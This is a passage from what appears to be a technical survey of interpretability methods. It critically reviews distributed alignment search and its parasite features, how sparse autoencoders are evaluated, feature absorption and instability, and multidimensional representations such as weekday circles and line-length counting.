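A trained patch can also connect two directions that the model uses for different purposes. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) begins with a thought experiment about a language model that correctly writes "the key is" and "the keys are". The experiment adds one neuron that equals −1 when the subject is masculine and +1 when it is feminine. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so the new model produces the same output as the old one on every text.

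We can now patch from a sentence about a woman into one about a man, along the direction halfway between the new neuron's axis and a perpendicular direction that controls the number of the verb. The neuron's value differs by 2 between the sentences. If the sentences have the same value along the number direction, the patch adds 1 along each of the two directions. If adding 1 along the number direction is enough to change the verb, the model continues "The man next to the counter" with "are". Distributed alignment search would count this as a success for an algorithm in which feminine subjects take plural verbs, although the model does not follow that rule.

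Sutter, Yao and colleagues call such a combination a parasite feature. They consider Makelov and colleagues' illusion a special case, but this combination is harder to detect. The model uses the verb-number direction whenever it makes a verb agree, so that direction is not silent. A real model may also use the gender direction, for example to choose between "he" and "she". There may then be no unconnected part to remove, and the patched state may be similar to states that other texts produce.

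They looked for parasite features with a slightly more flexible method than the usual rotation, which can also stretch the plane of the first two rotated coordinates before patching one of them. The patch then has the form

h′ = h_b + (r · (h_s − h_b)) w, with r · w = 1,

where h_b is the state in the run we are changing and h_s is the state in the other run. A pure rotation forces r and w to be the same vector. With stretching they can differ, so the patch can read gender with r and change verb number with w. It would be too simple to forbid this, because a genuine feature may also have different detecting and producing directions. The flexibility that lets in parasite features may be needed to capture real ones.

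For the agreement task, the method was trained to make feminine subjects produce plural verbs, and it succeeded in Pythia-1b. In Qwen2-1.5b, at the best layer, the patch raised the odds of the intended verb form about 17-fold, versus about 8-fold for a pure rotation. In GPT-2 Medium, both methods raised the odds about 12-fold, so the standard method can also create this effect. In another test, Llama 3.1 8B judged sentences such as "The concert was impressive and rewarding", and the method learned to control the verdict based on whether the subject was entertainment or food. Patching between the two topics raised the odds of the intended verdict 37-fold on average, even though the adjectives stayed the same.

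The carry variable in addition is a more worrying example than the implausible rule about feminine subjects and plural verbs, because a published benchmark proposes it as a plausible part of how models add. Llama 3.1 8B gets more than 99 per cent of two-digit sums right, but pure rotations had failed to find the variable. The more flexible method succeeded at layer 20, and its patches changed the answer by 10, as the algorithm predicts. Sutter, Yao and colleagues then trained the method to use the same difference between sums with and without a carry to change the answer by each number from 1 to 9. It reached at least 96.6 per cent accuracy for every number. A carry would not change a sum by 7, so the method's success at changing it by 10 is weak evidence that the model uses a carry variable.

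They also removed the two-dimensional subspace that the method had found for changes of 10. The model's accuracy on addition fell only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent, while removing random subspaces left it at 99.12 per cent on average. This suggests that the model hardly needs the subspace, although other parts of the model may have compensated. The model might still have a carry variable that the method missed, perhaps in a nonlinear form.

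### When two directions are unrelated

To call a feature parasitic, we have to know that the model doesn't itself connect the two directions. Sutter, Yao and colleagues require the directions to be "causally independent" but say this is hard to define for a neural network. They offer two conditions and think either should generally be enough. The first is that the properties are unrelated in the training data, as a subject's gender and a verb's number are in English, so a competent model should process them separately. The second is that the directions don't interact inside the model, meaning that moving the state along the separating direction doesn't affect the point at which the other direction changes the output. Neither condition is necessary, because a model might process related properties separately, or let two directions interact and then cancel out the result.

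The first condition settles the agreement case but not the addition case, because a carry is obviously related to the tens digit. For addition, the argument rests on the removal test, the success with other numbers and the geometry of the learned plane. When Sutter, Yao and colleagues moved states around that plane, sums with and without a carry separated along one diagonal, while the answer changed along the perpendicular one. In a comparison with genuine number agreement, singular and plural subjects already lay in the regions that produced their own verb forms. This comparison is useful, but a right angle alone is weak evidence that two directions are unrelated, because the directions that detect and produce the same feature in Garg and colleagues' construction are also almost perpendicular.

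### Aligning any algorithm with any network

Rotating and stretching are linear operations, but the theory of causal abstraction doesn't require the map from activations to variables to be linear. Sutter, Minder and colleagues asked what happens if the map can be any function that has an inverse. They prove that any algorithm for a task can then be aligned perfectly with any network, on five assumptions:

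- the possible inputs are countable, as texts are;
- different inputs give different activations at every layer;
- at every layer, each possible output has some activation that produces it;
- the network's layers and neurons can be divided up to match the order of the algorithm's steps;
- the network solves the task.

These assumptions are fairly mild. Sutter, Minder and colleagues prove that the second is almost certain to hold for a randomly initialised transformer, if we ignore rounding. The third can fail in theory for models with large vocabularies but seems to hold in practice. Roughly, the theorem holds because an activation that is unique to its input contains all the information about that input. A sufficiently complicated map can use this information to work out the algorithm's answer and then choose an activation that makes the network give that answer, so the map does the computation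 that we wanted to attribute to the network.

Something close to this happens in practice. Sutter, Minder and colleagues trained nonlinear maps on Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, using a version of the task with Mary and John. The maps reached 100 per cent interchange intervention accuracy on models with random weights, which cannot do the task. The 410-million-parameter model started to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer map aligned almost perfectly with it throughout training, including before the first step. The accuracy of linear maps followed the model's own performance much more closely, and came close to 100 per cent only once the model had finished training.

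This is a reason to prefer linear maps, since they can compute less themselves. But Sutter, Minder and colleagues say they cannot turn this intuition into a formal argument. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy, which suggests that they too can partly learn the task. Restricting the map also means assuming in advance how the network stores its variables. In a small network trained to compare two pairs of inputs, linear maps found the intermediate results in the first two layers but much less well in the third, while nonlinear maps found them equally well in all three. The third layer might store the results nonlinearly, or the nonlinear maps might be computing them. Sutter, Minder and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma. Linear maps may miss variables the network uses, but unrestricted maps can find variables it doesn't use. Researchers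 faced the same problem when deciding how complex probes should be, and never agreed on a solution.

Testing on new kinds of input can expose a map that has memorised its training pairs, but not one that uses a pathway available on every input. The nonlinear maps scored poorly when the training and test sentences used different names, so they had partly memorised the names. But the misleading linear directions passed tests of this kind. Makelov and colleagues tested their MLP direction on new names, objects, places and sentence templates, and Sutter, Yao and colleagues tested the link between topic and sentiment on new nouns and adjectives.

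## Whether sparse autoencoders recover the model's own features

To use a probe or distributed alignment search, a researcher has to guess in advance what the model tracks, such as sentiment or a carry in addition. A sparse autoencoder instead learns a large dictionary of directions from the activations alone, and researchers work out afterwards what each direction responds to. This would avoid much of the trouble with badly chosen concepts, provided the model itself uses those directions.

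### How the method works

Researchers train a sparse autoencoder on activations recorded from a finished model. For each activation h, its encoder computes a list of numbers

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc),

where σ is a function that sets most of the entries to zero. Each entry z_i is the strength of one latent. The decoder then rebuilds the activation from the few latents that are active:

ĥ = z_1 d_1 + z_2 d_2 + … + b_dec.

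Each latent therefore has a detecting vector, which is a row of W_enc, and a producing vector d_i. Gemma-2-2B's residual stream has 2,304 dimensions, and a typical dictionary for it has 73,728 latents, of which perhaps 160 are active on any one token.

In the original design, training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(z_1 + z_2 + …).

The first term is the reconstruction error and the second is a penalty on activity. A larger λ gives fewer active latents and a worse reconstruction. The vectors d_i must have length 1, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by making them longer and the strengths smaller.

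Newer designs control sparsity in other ways. TopK keeps the k strongest latents on each token and sets the rest to zero. BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch of tokens, so some tokens can use more latents than others. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent. A Matryoshka autoencoder must also rebuild the activation from the first part of its dictionary alone, which pushes common, general concepts into that part.

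According to the superposition hypothesis, every activation is a sum of a few feature vectors from a large set. If so, a dictionary that can accurately rebuild activations from a few vectors seems likely to contain the model's own features. This isn't guaranteed, because the same activations might also be sums of a few other vectors. Proofs that the method recovers the right features need strong conditions. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) cites a proof by Cui and colleagues that requires features to be extremely sparse and no two of their directions to have a positive dot product. At most 2d directions in d dimensions can meet the second condition, far fewer than superposition allows.

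### The Golden Gate Bridge and other early results

In 2023 two groups, one of them at Anthropic, trained sparse autoencoders on small transformers and found latents including ones for DNA sequences and legal terminology. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, then trained dictionaries of up to 34 million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial Anthropic model. The best-known latent responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. Anthropic reported that it was active on the bridge's English name, on discussions of the bridge in Japanese, Chinese and Greek, and on pictures of it. When the researchers fixed the latent's activation at ten times its usual maximum, the model described itself as the bridge.

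The latent's response to pictures is probably the strongest part of this evidence. The researchers trained the autoencoder only on text, so a latent that only detected particular phrases should not have been active on a photograph. But neither this nor the steering result is much evidence about the millions of other latents, which nobody has examined as closely.

### Tests with known features

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features to check a dictionary against, so Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, made artificial activations from features they chose themselves. They drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and built each activation by adding about 20 of them at varying strengths. They then trained four sparse autoencoder designs on these activations, each with 3,200 latents and about 20 active at once to match the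 data.

When all the features were equally common, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka explained about 67 per cent of the variance in the activations but recovered almost none of the features. With BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any decoder vector. TopK recovered 99.9 per cent of them. Korznikov and colleagues think TopK succeeded because its strict limit on every activation allows fewer alternative solutions.

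Real features differ greatly in how often they occur, so a second version of the test made some features up to 20,000 times as common as others. All four designs now explained about 71 per cent of the variance. TopK recovered 43 per cent of the features and the other three recovered 7 to 9 per cent, almost all of them among the most common.

A reconstruction of 67 per cent is arguably not very accurate, since dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B reach about 85 per cent. The test also has many active features for its number of dimensions. With 20 features active in 100 dimensions, the typical interference on a reading is √20/√100, or about 0.45, compared with about 0.26 for 160 active features in 2,304 dimensions. Even with the true directions, an encoder in this test would often mistake absent features for present ones.

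*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) used less crowded data, with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions and about 34 active at once. Many of the features form hierarchies, in which one feature can be present only if another is, as "golden retriever" requires "dog". Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained dictionaries of 4,096 latents, on the assumption that a real model also has more features than any dictionary. They scored each latent as a detector of the feature it matched best, using F1, which combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of real cases detected. A perfect F1 score is 1. The best design, Matryoshka, reached about 0.88, while supervised probes trained on the same activations averaged 0.97.

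A design called Matching Pursuit, which picks its latents one at a time, gave the best reconstructions but matched the true features poorly. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made the features overlap more, its reconstructions improved and its matches got worse, apparently because it had learned to exploit the overlaps.

Every feature in these data is linear by construction, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso attribute the errors to the autoencoders rather than to the linear representation hypothesis. That is right for their data, but it doesn't show whether real models satisfy the hypothesis. The ranking of designs seems to depend heavily on how one makes the data, because Matryoshka did best here but was among the three failures in the other test. In both tests, however, a dictionary's reconstruction error was a poor guide to whether it had found the right features.

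### Dictionaries with random parts

For real activations, Korznikov and colleagues tested whether the usual measures of quality can tell a trained dictionary from a partly random one. They trained several designs on Gemma-2-2B and Llama 3 8B, and compared them with three restricted versions:

- Frozen decoder: the vectors d_i stay at their random starting values, and only the encoder learns.
- Soft-frozen decoder: the vectors d_i can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start.
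- Frozen encoder: the detecting vectors stay random, and only the thresholds and the decoder learn.

In the interpretability test, one language model describes a latent from texts that activate it, and another uses the description to predict which of 100 further texts activate it. The probing test finds the latents that best indicate a concept, such as a person's profession or the language of a text, and measures how well they classify new examples. The editing test copies latents from one word to another. For example, a successful edit from "Tokyo" to "Paris" makes the model place Paris in Japan but still output French as the language spoken there.

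These are the results for BatchTopK at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 160 active latents:

| Dictionary | Variance explained | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

In Korznikov and colleagues' summary, the random versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for the fully trained dictionaries, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing. These figures make the random versions look slightly better than they are, because they use the best one for each test. The frozen decoder came close to the trained dictionary on probing but did much worse on editing, while the soft-frozen decoder matched it on editing but did worse on probing. Across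 two designs, two models and three layers, the trained dictionaries explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons. They did significantly better on single-latent probing in 21 of the 30 and on editing in 20.

A good score on these tests is still weak evidence that a dictionary contains the model's own features. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a given feature direction has less than a 10^−315 chance of lying within the allowed range of any soft-frozen vector. A dictionary that almost certainly lacks the true directions can therefore edit the model's answers as well as a fully trained one.

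The results don't show that trained dictionaries have learned nothing, partly because the random versions still involve some training. The frozen-decoder version has a trained encoder, which determines when each latent is active, and the interpretability and probing tests depend on when latents are active. In the soft-frozen version, the decoder vectors can also move within a limit. If r is a latent's random start and f is a feature direction perpendicular to it, both unit vectors, then 0.8r + 0.6f is within the limit and has a cosine of 0.6 with f, almost 30 times the typical overlap between random directions in 2,304 dimensions.

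This freedom may not fully explain the results. When Korznikov and colleagues raised the limit from 0.8 to 0.95, which allows a cosine of only about 0.31 with f, the editing score fell from 0.73 to 0.68 and the probing score from 0.66 to 0.64. They also suggest that a large dictionary can do well on probing by chance, since some of its tens of thousands of latents will correlate with any given concept. They describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate sparse autoencoders, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm".

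In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) found further problems with the tests. Two standard benchmarks remove selected latents and measure the effect on probes for particular concepts. Their scores could fall as an autoencoder trained for longer. Other tests were noisy. For single-latent probing, Chanin estimated that the scores from two single runs must differ by about 0.035 for the difference to be trustworthy. The gap between 0.69 and 0.72 is smaller, although Korznikov and colleagues averaged three runs. The most reliable test was a version of probing with 113 datasets instead of 5, and even this separated variants of the same design poorly.

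### When the wrong dictionary has a lower loss

Better tests and longer training would not solve every problem, because the model's own features do not always give the lowest loss. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) illustrates this with a model that represents coloured shapes. The model has six features, three for colours and three for shapes, and represents a blue square as the sum of "blue" and "square". A dictionary of six latents can rebuild every coloured shape with two latents active, but a dictionary of nine can have a separate latent for each of the nine combinations, so that only one needs to be active.

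Suppose the six feature directions are perpendicular and have length 1. With six latents, one per feature, the activity penalty for a blue square is proportional to 1 + 1 = 2. With nine latents, one per combination, the blue-square latent points along (blue + square)/√2 and has strength √2, so the penalty is proportional to about 1.41. Both sets of latents reconstruct the input perfectly, so the nine combinations have the lower loss even though the model has only six features.

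Leask and colleagues looked for this effect in eight dictionaries for GPT-2 Small, with between 768 and 98,304 latents. They first compared the 768-latent and 1,536-latent dictionaries and found that 657 latents in the larger one had no close match in the smaller one, including a latent for the phrase "make sure". Adding such latents to the smaller dictionary usually improved its reconstructions, so the smaller dictionary had been missing information. Other latents in the larger dictionaries resembled several latents in a smaller one, as a latent for "blue square" would resemble latents for "blue" and "square".

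They then trained a second sparse autoencoder on the decoder vectors of a dictionary with 49,152 latents, to test whether those vectors were combinations of more basic ones. The second autoencoder described each decoder vector using about four vectors from a set of 2,304. For example, it split a latent for Albert Einstein into vectors for science, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words beginning with E. Given only the descriptions of a latent's parts, a language model picked the right latent from five options 73 per cent of the time.

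Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size gives a complete list of indivisible features, and recommend choosing a size to suit the task. The evidence that small dictionaries miss features is strong. It is less clear that the latents in large dictionaries are just combinations of more basic vectors, because the basic vectors explained only 55 per cent of the variance in the decoder vectors. A model could have a separate feature for Einstein whose direction happens to lie near those for science and Germany. Settling this would require testing whether later layers respond to the Einstein direction in a way that the science and Germany directions do not explain.

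A similar problem arises when one feature implies another. Any activation that represents the word "short" should also represent that the word starts with S. An autoencoder can use two latents for this, or it can build the S direction into the "short" latent and leave the general "starts with S" latent off. The second option activates fewer latents without harming the reconstruction. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) calls this feature absorption.

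The first experiment used four artificial features at right angles to each other. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four. But when feature 1 could occur only with feature 0, one latent represented their sum, and the latent for feature 0 stopped responding whenever feature 1 was present.

Chanin and colleagues found the same pattern in a public dictionary for Gemma-2-2B. One latent detected words starting with S fairly well, with an F1 score of 0.81, but did not activate on "short". A different latent, which responded to variants of "short", activated instead. Its decoder vector had a cosine of only 0.12 with a probe for "starts with S", about a fifth of the main latent's. But it activated about five times as strongly on "short" as the main latent did on other words, so it added a similar amount of the S direction. Switching it off strongly reduced the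 model's ability to name the word's first letter, but made no significant difference once the S direction had been removed from its decoder vector. The model was therefore using the S direction on "short" even though the latent that seemed to represent it was off.

Absorption occurred in every dictionary they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and was more common in larger and sparser dictionaries. Researchers can easily miss it because they usually interpret a latent by reading the texts that activate it. Reading those texts checks what Anthropic's July 2024 *Circuits Updates* call specificity, the probability that the concept is present when the latent is active. But absorption reduces sensitivity, the probability that the latent is active when the concept is present. A latent that seems to detect deception could be perfectly specific and still miss some kinds of deception because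 more specialised latents have absorbed them.

Measuring sensitivity requires finding examples of the concept without using the latent. The Anthropic researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rate how relevant several concepts were to 160,000 snippets of text, then checked how often the matching latents were active. They found some evidence that several latents jointly represent a broad topic, though this may not explain every case where a latent was inactive on relevant text. The Golden Gate Bridge was too rare in the snippets to test.

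### Training the same dictionary twice

If an autoencoder finds the model's own features, training it again from a different random start should produce the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* by pairing the latents of two autoencoders to maximise their average similarity. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors both matched those of the same partner, each with a cosine of at least 0.7. Two autoencoders with about 33,000 latents, trained on an MLP block in Pythia-160M, shared 42 per cent of them. Two with 131,000 latents, trained on Llama 3 8B, shared 30 per cent.

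Even among nine dictionaries for the Pythia model, about 35 per cent of the latents in any one dictionary appeared in none of the others. Some had clear meanings, such as abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of activation space, not a complete list of what the model uses.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK dictionaries, each with 16,384 latents, on the residual stream of GPT-2. For each latent, they counted how many of the other 95 dictionaries contained a similar decoder vector. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75 per cent of them. About half of the latents were stable, reappearing in at least 95 per cent of the other dictionaries, while about 10 per cent were unstable, reappearing in at most 5 per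 cent. Longer training reduced the unstable share, but it levelled off at about 8 per cent after 10 billion tokens.

Removing stable latents damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. Unstable latents tended to respond to surface details, such as punctuation or word fragments. These results are more encouraging than Paulo and Belrose's, though some of the difference may come from the models and dictionary sizes, since Paulo and Belrose found more agreement between smaller dictionaries.

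The unstable latents differed between runs but tended to lie in the same subspace. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data in which 80 features pointed in general directions and 20 lay in a single plane. Different runs consistently recovered the 80, but found matching vectors for the 20 only about a quarter of the time. A plane has no natural pair of axes, so each run can represent it with different vectors. An unstable latent may therefore come from a real part of the model's representation even if its own direction is arbitrary.

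Stability also distinguishes trained models from random ones better than interpretability scores do. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained dictionaries on a version of GPT-2 with random weights, few latents were stable, but the automatic interpretability scores could still be high. A latent's reappearance across runs is therefore useful evidence that it reflects something the model has learned. But it can't establish that the latent matches a feature the model uses, because memorised combinations and absorbed features lower the loss in every run and could reappear just as reliably.

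Some methods produce more stable dictionaries, but these may reconstruct activations less accurately. In the same study, the original design with an activity penalty had almost no unstable latents but explained only 83 to 86 per cent of the variance, compared with 89 per cent for TopK. Gerasimov and colleagues made more stable dictionaries by pooling the latents from several dictionaries, keeping those that reappeared most often, and training the result briefly. The new dictionaries reconstructed activations about as well as ordinary ones, but this method requires training several dictionaries first.

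### What the dictionary leaves out

Even a good dictionary doesn't reconstruct activations perfectly. In the dictionaries that Leask and colleagues trained, increasing the number of latents from 768 to 98,304 reduced the squared error from 2.72 to 1.14, but the last doubling reduced it by only 6 per cent. The part of the activations that a dictionary misses can matter for a particular concept, as it did in the failed attempt to break down a probe for cheating.

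The errors that sparse autoencoders make when reconstructing activations are systematic rather than random, and adding latents does not simply remove them. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, found that a linear function of the original activation could predict about half of the error vector and more than 90 per cent of the variation in its length. Larger dictionaries also did badly on mostly the same texts as smaller ones. Engels and colleagues suggest that the part of the error they couldn't predict linearly may differ in kind from the rest.

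Some of the missing features may be too rare to learn. In the July 2024 *Circuits Updates*, Olah points out that a dictionary with 13 million features had some for neighbourhoods of San Francisco, while Claude could also answer questions about the city's small coffee shops and street corners. He estimates that there are at least a hundred such places per neighbourhood, which suggests at least a hundred times as many features, each much rarer. A latent for one coffee shop would hardly ever reduce the reconstruction error, so training is unlikely to produce one. Results on the artificial data with uneven frequencies showed the same bias towards common features. Olah's estimate assumes that the model has a separate feature for each place it can answer questions about. If it represents a coffee shop by combining features for the street, the type of business and so on, there may be far fewer features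 to find.

Researchers still use sparse autoencoders despite these problems. Anthropic's June 2026 *Circuits Updates* describe using them to study safety-relevant behaviour in transcripts and introduce a version that averages the residual stream over a whole conversation turn before breaking it into latents. In one example, a model wrongly answered that 95 is the highest number below 100 that doesn't contain a 9. The strongest latents from an ordinary autoencoder were about digits and arithmetic, while the strongest from the new version was about incorrect answers to number puzzles.

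A language model acting as judge preferred the new version's latents as a description of a turn 77 per cent of the time. But it picked the right turn out of ten from these latents only 74 per cent of the time, compared with 95 per cent for ordinary latents. Both scores measure how well the latents describe a conversation to a reader. They aren't evidence that the model being studied uses these directions, especially since the averaged vector doesn't have to match that model's residual stream at any position.

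## Features that need several dimensions, and representations that are not linear

Some features seem to need more than one direction. The standard example is the days of the week, which some language models arrange in a circle. A sparse autoencoder gives every latent its own direction and cannot record that several latents belong together.

### A circle of weekdays

Suppose a model places the seven days evenly around a circle of radius 1. Counting Monday as 0, day k sits at an angle of 2πk/7, or about 51.4 degrees times k, and its coordinates are

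(cos 2πk/7, sin 2πk/7).

Tuesday and Sunday are both at 0.62 on the first axis because they are equally far from Monday. They differ on the second axis, where Tuesday is at 0.78 and Sunday is at −0.78.

A tilted axis can give every day a different reading. If we tilt it by about 13 degrees, the readings from Monday to Sunday are 0.97, 0.78, 0, −0.78, −0.97, −0.43 and 0.43. But these numbers are awkward to calculate with. Going three days forward lowers Monday's reading by 1.76 and raises Thursday's by 1.22. In the plane, "three days later" is the same rotation for every day, by about 154 degrees:

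(x, y) → (−0.90x − 0.43y, 0.43x − 0.90y).

This rotation takes Monday, at (1, 0), to Thursday, at (−0.90, 0.43). A rotation is a linear map, so a single weight matrix can perform it.

Each day still has its own direction within the plane. The dot product with Tuesday's direction, (0.62, 0.78), is 1 for Tuesday, 0.62 for Monday and Wednesday, and negative for the other days. A threshold of 0.8 therefore separates Tuesday from the other days. A linear probe for Tuesday can succeed whether the model has a circle or seven unrelated directions, so we can't use its success to distinguish between them.

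### Finding the circles

Any two directions span a plane, so we need a way to tell a two-dimensional feature from a pair of ordinary ones. Joshua Engels and colleagues, in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, call a feature reducible if we can rotate and shift its coordinates so that it splits into two parts that are either statistically independent or never active together. They give latitude and longitude as an example of independent parts, and dog breeds, with one direction for each breed, as an example of parts that are never active together. The circle of weekdays is irreducible because a day's coordinate on one axis always narrows down its coordinate on the other, and most days have nonzero coordinates on both.

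Real data rarely meet these conditions exactly, so Engels and colleagues measure how far a feature is from meeting them, which they accept makes irreducibility a matter of degree. The definition is purely statistical, so it can't show whether a model uses the plane as a unit.

Engels and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to find candidates. If two latents represented the days of the week along the axes of a circle, both would have to be active for most of the days. The sparsity penalty discourages this, so a large dictionary tends to learn many latents spread around the circle, each similar to its neighbours. The researchers grouped latents with high cosine similarity, rebuilt activations from one group at a time, and examined the shapes. In GPT-2 they found the days, the months and the years of the twentieth century, each in order around a circle, and in Mistral 7B they found days and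 months. The three GPT-2 groups ranked 9th, 28th and 15th out of 1,000 on a combined measure of irreducibility. The researchers could interpret few of the other groups, and they don't know whether multidimensional features are rare or their method misses them.

### Whether models calculate with the circles

To test this, Engels and colleagues used prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Llama 3 8B answered 29 of 49 weekday questions and 143 of 144 month questions correctly, and Mistral 7B answered 31 and 125. GPT-2 answered only 8 and 10 correctly, so a model can have the circles without being able to do this arithmetic.

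They then fitted a linear map from the state at the day's token to a point on the circle. To intervene, they set the two circle coordinates to those of a different day and replaced the rest of the state with its average over all the prompts. In the early layers of both larger models, this changed the answer almost as much as copying in the whole state from a prompt about the other day. The two coordinates are therefore enough to specify the day for the later layers. When they tried points inside and outside the circle in Mistral, the answer depended mostly on the angle.

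When Engels and colleagues intervened at layer 8 of Mistral with the fitted map, the new answer's score ended up 2.58 above the original answer's on average. With the plane that the sparse autoencoder had found, the gap was 2.01. When they applied the layer 8 maps at layer 6, the fitted map left the two answers about level, but the autoencoder's plane still produced a gap of 2.32. This is quite good evidence that the plane is a real feature of the model. They fitted both maps to activations and didn't train either to change the output, so they avoided the main problem with distributed alignment search.

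### One feature or seven

Lee and colleagues list the circle as a counterexample to the strong linear representation hypothesis, along with a spiral that three models use for numbers in two-digit addition. The circle can still be linear under Olah's definition, with each day on its own ray. He adds in Anthropic's July 2024 *Circuits Updates* that such a feature combines easily with others if its plane is almost perpendicular to them, and that the whole circle should shrink towards a common zero point as the feature weakens. The circles in GPT-2 fit this description, since each group usually varied most in intensity, so the full shape was more like a cone.

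On this view, a multidimensional feature is a continuous collection of one-dimensional features, none of which is special. To tell whether a model has one such feature for the days of the week or seven separate features, one for each day, Olah suggests checking whether the points between the days mean anything. If a model represents "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday, that favours a single continuous feature.

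Engels and colleagues tried something similar with phrases such as "very late on Monday". In Mistral, "very early" moved a day's representation towards the day before, and "very late" moved it towards the day after. This supports the continuous reading, but not conclusively, because a model with separate directions for Monday and Tuesday could produce the same result by activating both. The test also used layer 30, near the end of the network, while the interventions worked in the early layers. It therefore doesn't show that the model calculates with the points in between.

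The shape matters for steering because a straight path between two points on a curve leaves the curve. On our circle, the midpoint of the straight line from Monday to Thursday lies in a direction between Tuesday and Wednesday, but its length is only 0.22. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) describes a similar effect in a model whose predictions followed a bell curve. Steering in a straight line from the average state for a mean of 300 towards the average state for a mean of 700 gave predictions around 500 that were too spread out. Steering along the curve of intermediate states kept the spread about right.

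### Counting the characters in a line

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) gives a more detailed example by studying how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines. In text with a fixed line width, the model has to count the characters in the current line, compare the count with the width of earlier lines, and judge whether the next word will fit. Tokens don't come with character counts, so the model has to work them out. When the researchers wrapped prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters, the model placed the breaks correctly with high probability by the third line.

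When the researchers averaged the states for each character count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a twisting curve rather than a straight line along a single "count" direction. It took six dimensions to capture 95 per cent of their variance. A linear probe on an early layer still predicted the count with an R² of 0.985. This is possible because a weighted sum of the curve's coordinates can rise steadily as the line gets longer.

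Removing these six dimensions seriously harmed the model's predictions only where the next token was a line break. The researchers also took a line of 42 characters that had no room for the next word, "aluminum", and replaced the average component for a count of 42 with the average for other counts. Making this replacement in only the six dimensions was enough to change whether the model broke the line.

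A single direction would make it hard to tell 41 characters from 42, because the vectors would have to range from very short to very long, and normalisation would shrink the differences between the long ones. Making each count's vector similar to its neighbours and perpendicular to all the others would take about 150 dimensions, and the curve is a compromise between these two options. Olah had suspected in 2024 that models might bend a feature through extra dimensions to keep nearby values distinct, and warned against dismissing the smaller components as noise.

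The extra dimensions also help the model compare the count with the line width. If each quantity were a single number along a direction, an attention head could only multiply them, and the product would keep growing instead of peaking when the line is nearly full. On a circle, the head can do better. Suppose a count c sits at an angle of 2c degrees and a width w at 2w degrees. If the head turns the count by a further 10 degrees, the dot product is

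cos(2(w − c) − 10°),

which is largest when exactly five characters remain, whatever the width.

Gurnee and colleagues found heads that do this to the model's actual curves. Each head aligns each count with a slightly larger line width, so it attends to the previous line break when the current line is almost full. A single head could not distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17, but several heads with different offsets could together. Near the end of the network, the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word lie in almost perpendicular subspaces, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't. On real text, this boundary predicted line breaks with an AUROC of 0.91.

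### Ten features or one curve

The researchers first found the character count as ten separate features in a dictionary. Each feature is active over a range of counts, such as roughly 35 to 55 characters for one and 45 to 65 for another. For most counts, two features are active, and their relative strengths show where the count lies between them. The sum of the ten features reproduces the curve almost exactly, with slight kinks.

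Gurnee and colleagues regard the ten features and the curve as two descriptions of the same thing. Both imply nearly the same state for every count, so patching can't easily distinguish between them, though other evidence might.

Dictionaries of different sizes had features with very similar ranges, including the gradual widening at higher counts. If the features were arbitrary slices of a curve, a larger dictionary could cut it into thinner slices. The researchers think the start of the line may provide a natural anchor. They did find some splitting, but it didn't divide the count more finely, since three features covered the same range of about 20 to 45 characters and responded differently depending on the line width. A feature without an anchor may behave differently. For example, Gerasimov and colleagues found that each training run produced different vectors in the artificial plane.

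The curve gives a simpler description of what the attention heads do. With separate features, you have to list a connection between every count feature and every width feature, while a single twist of the curve describes all of these connections. Gurnee and colleagues call the extra work a "complexity tax". After finding one head that compares counts with widths, they used the curve to predict, correctly, that there would be others, because a single head could not bend its output enough.

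So the curve seems to explain this mechanism better, although that doesn't make the ten features wrong. A curve is also easier to draw once you know which variable to plot. The researchers began with one-dimensional probes and made little progress until they used the dictionary to work out what to look for. Dictionaries aren't always this helpful for finding curved features. *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* (2026) reports latents that were highly selective for numeric magnitude, but none of them rose steadily with it.

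### A code that uses length for position

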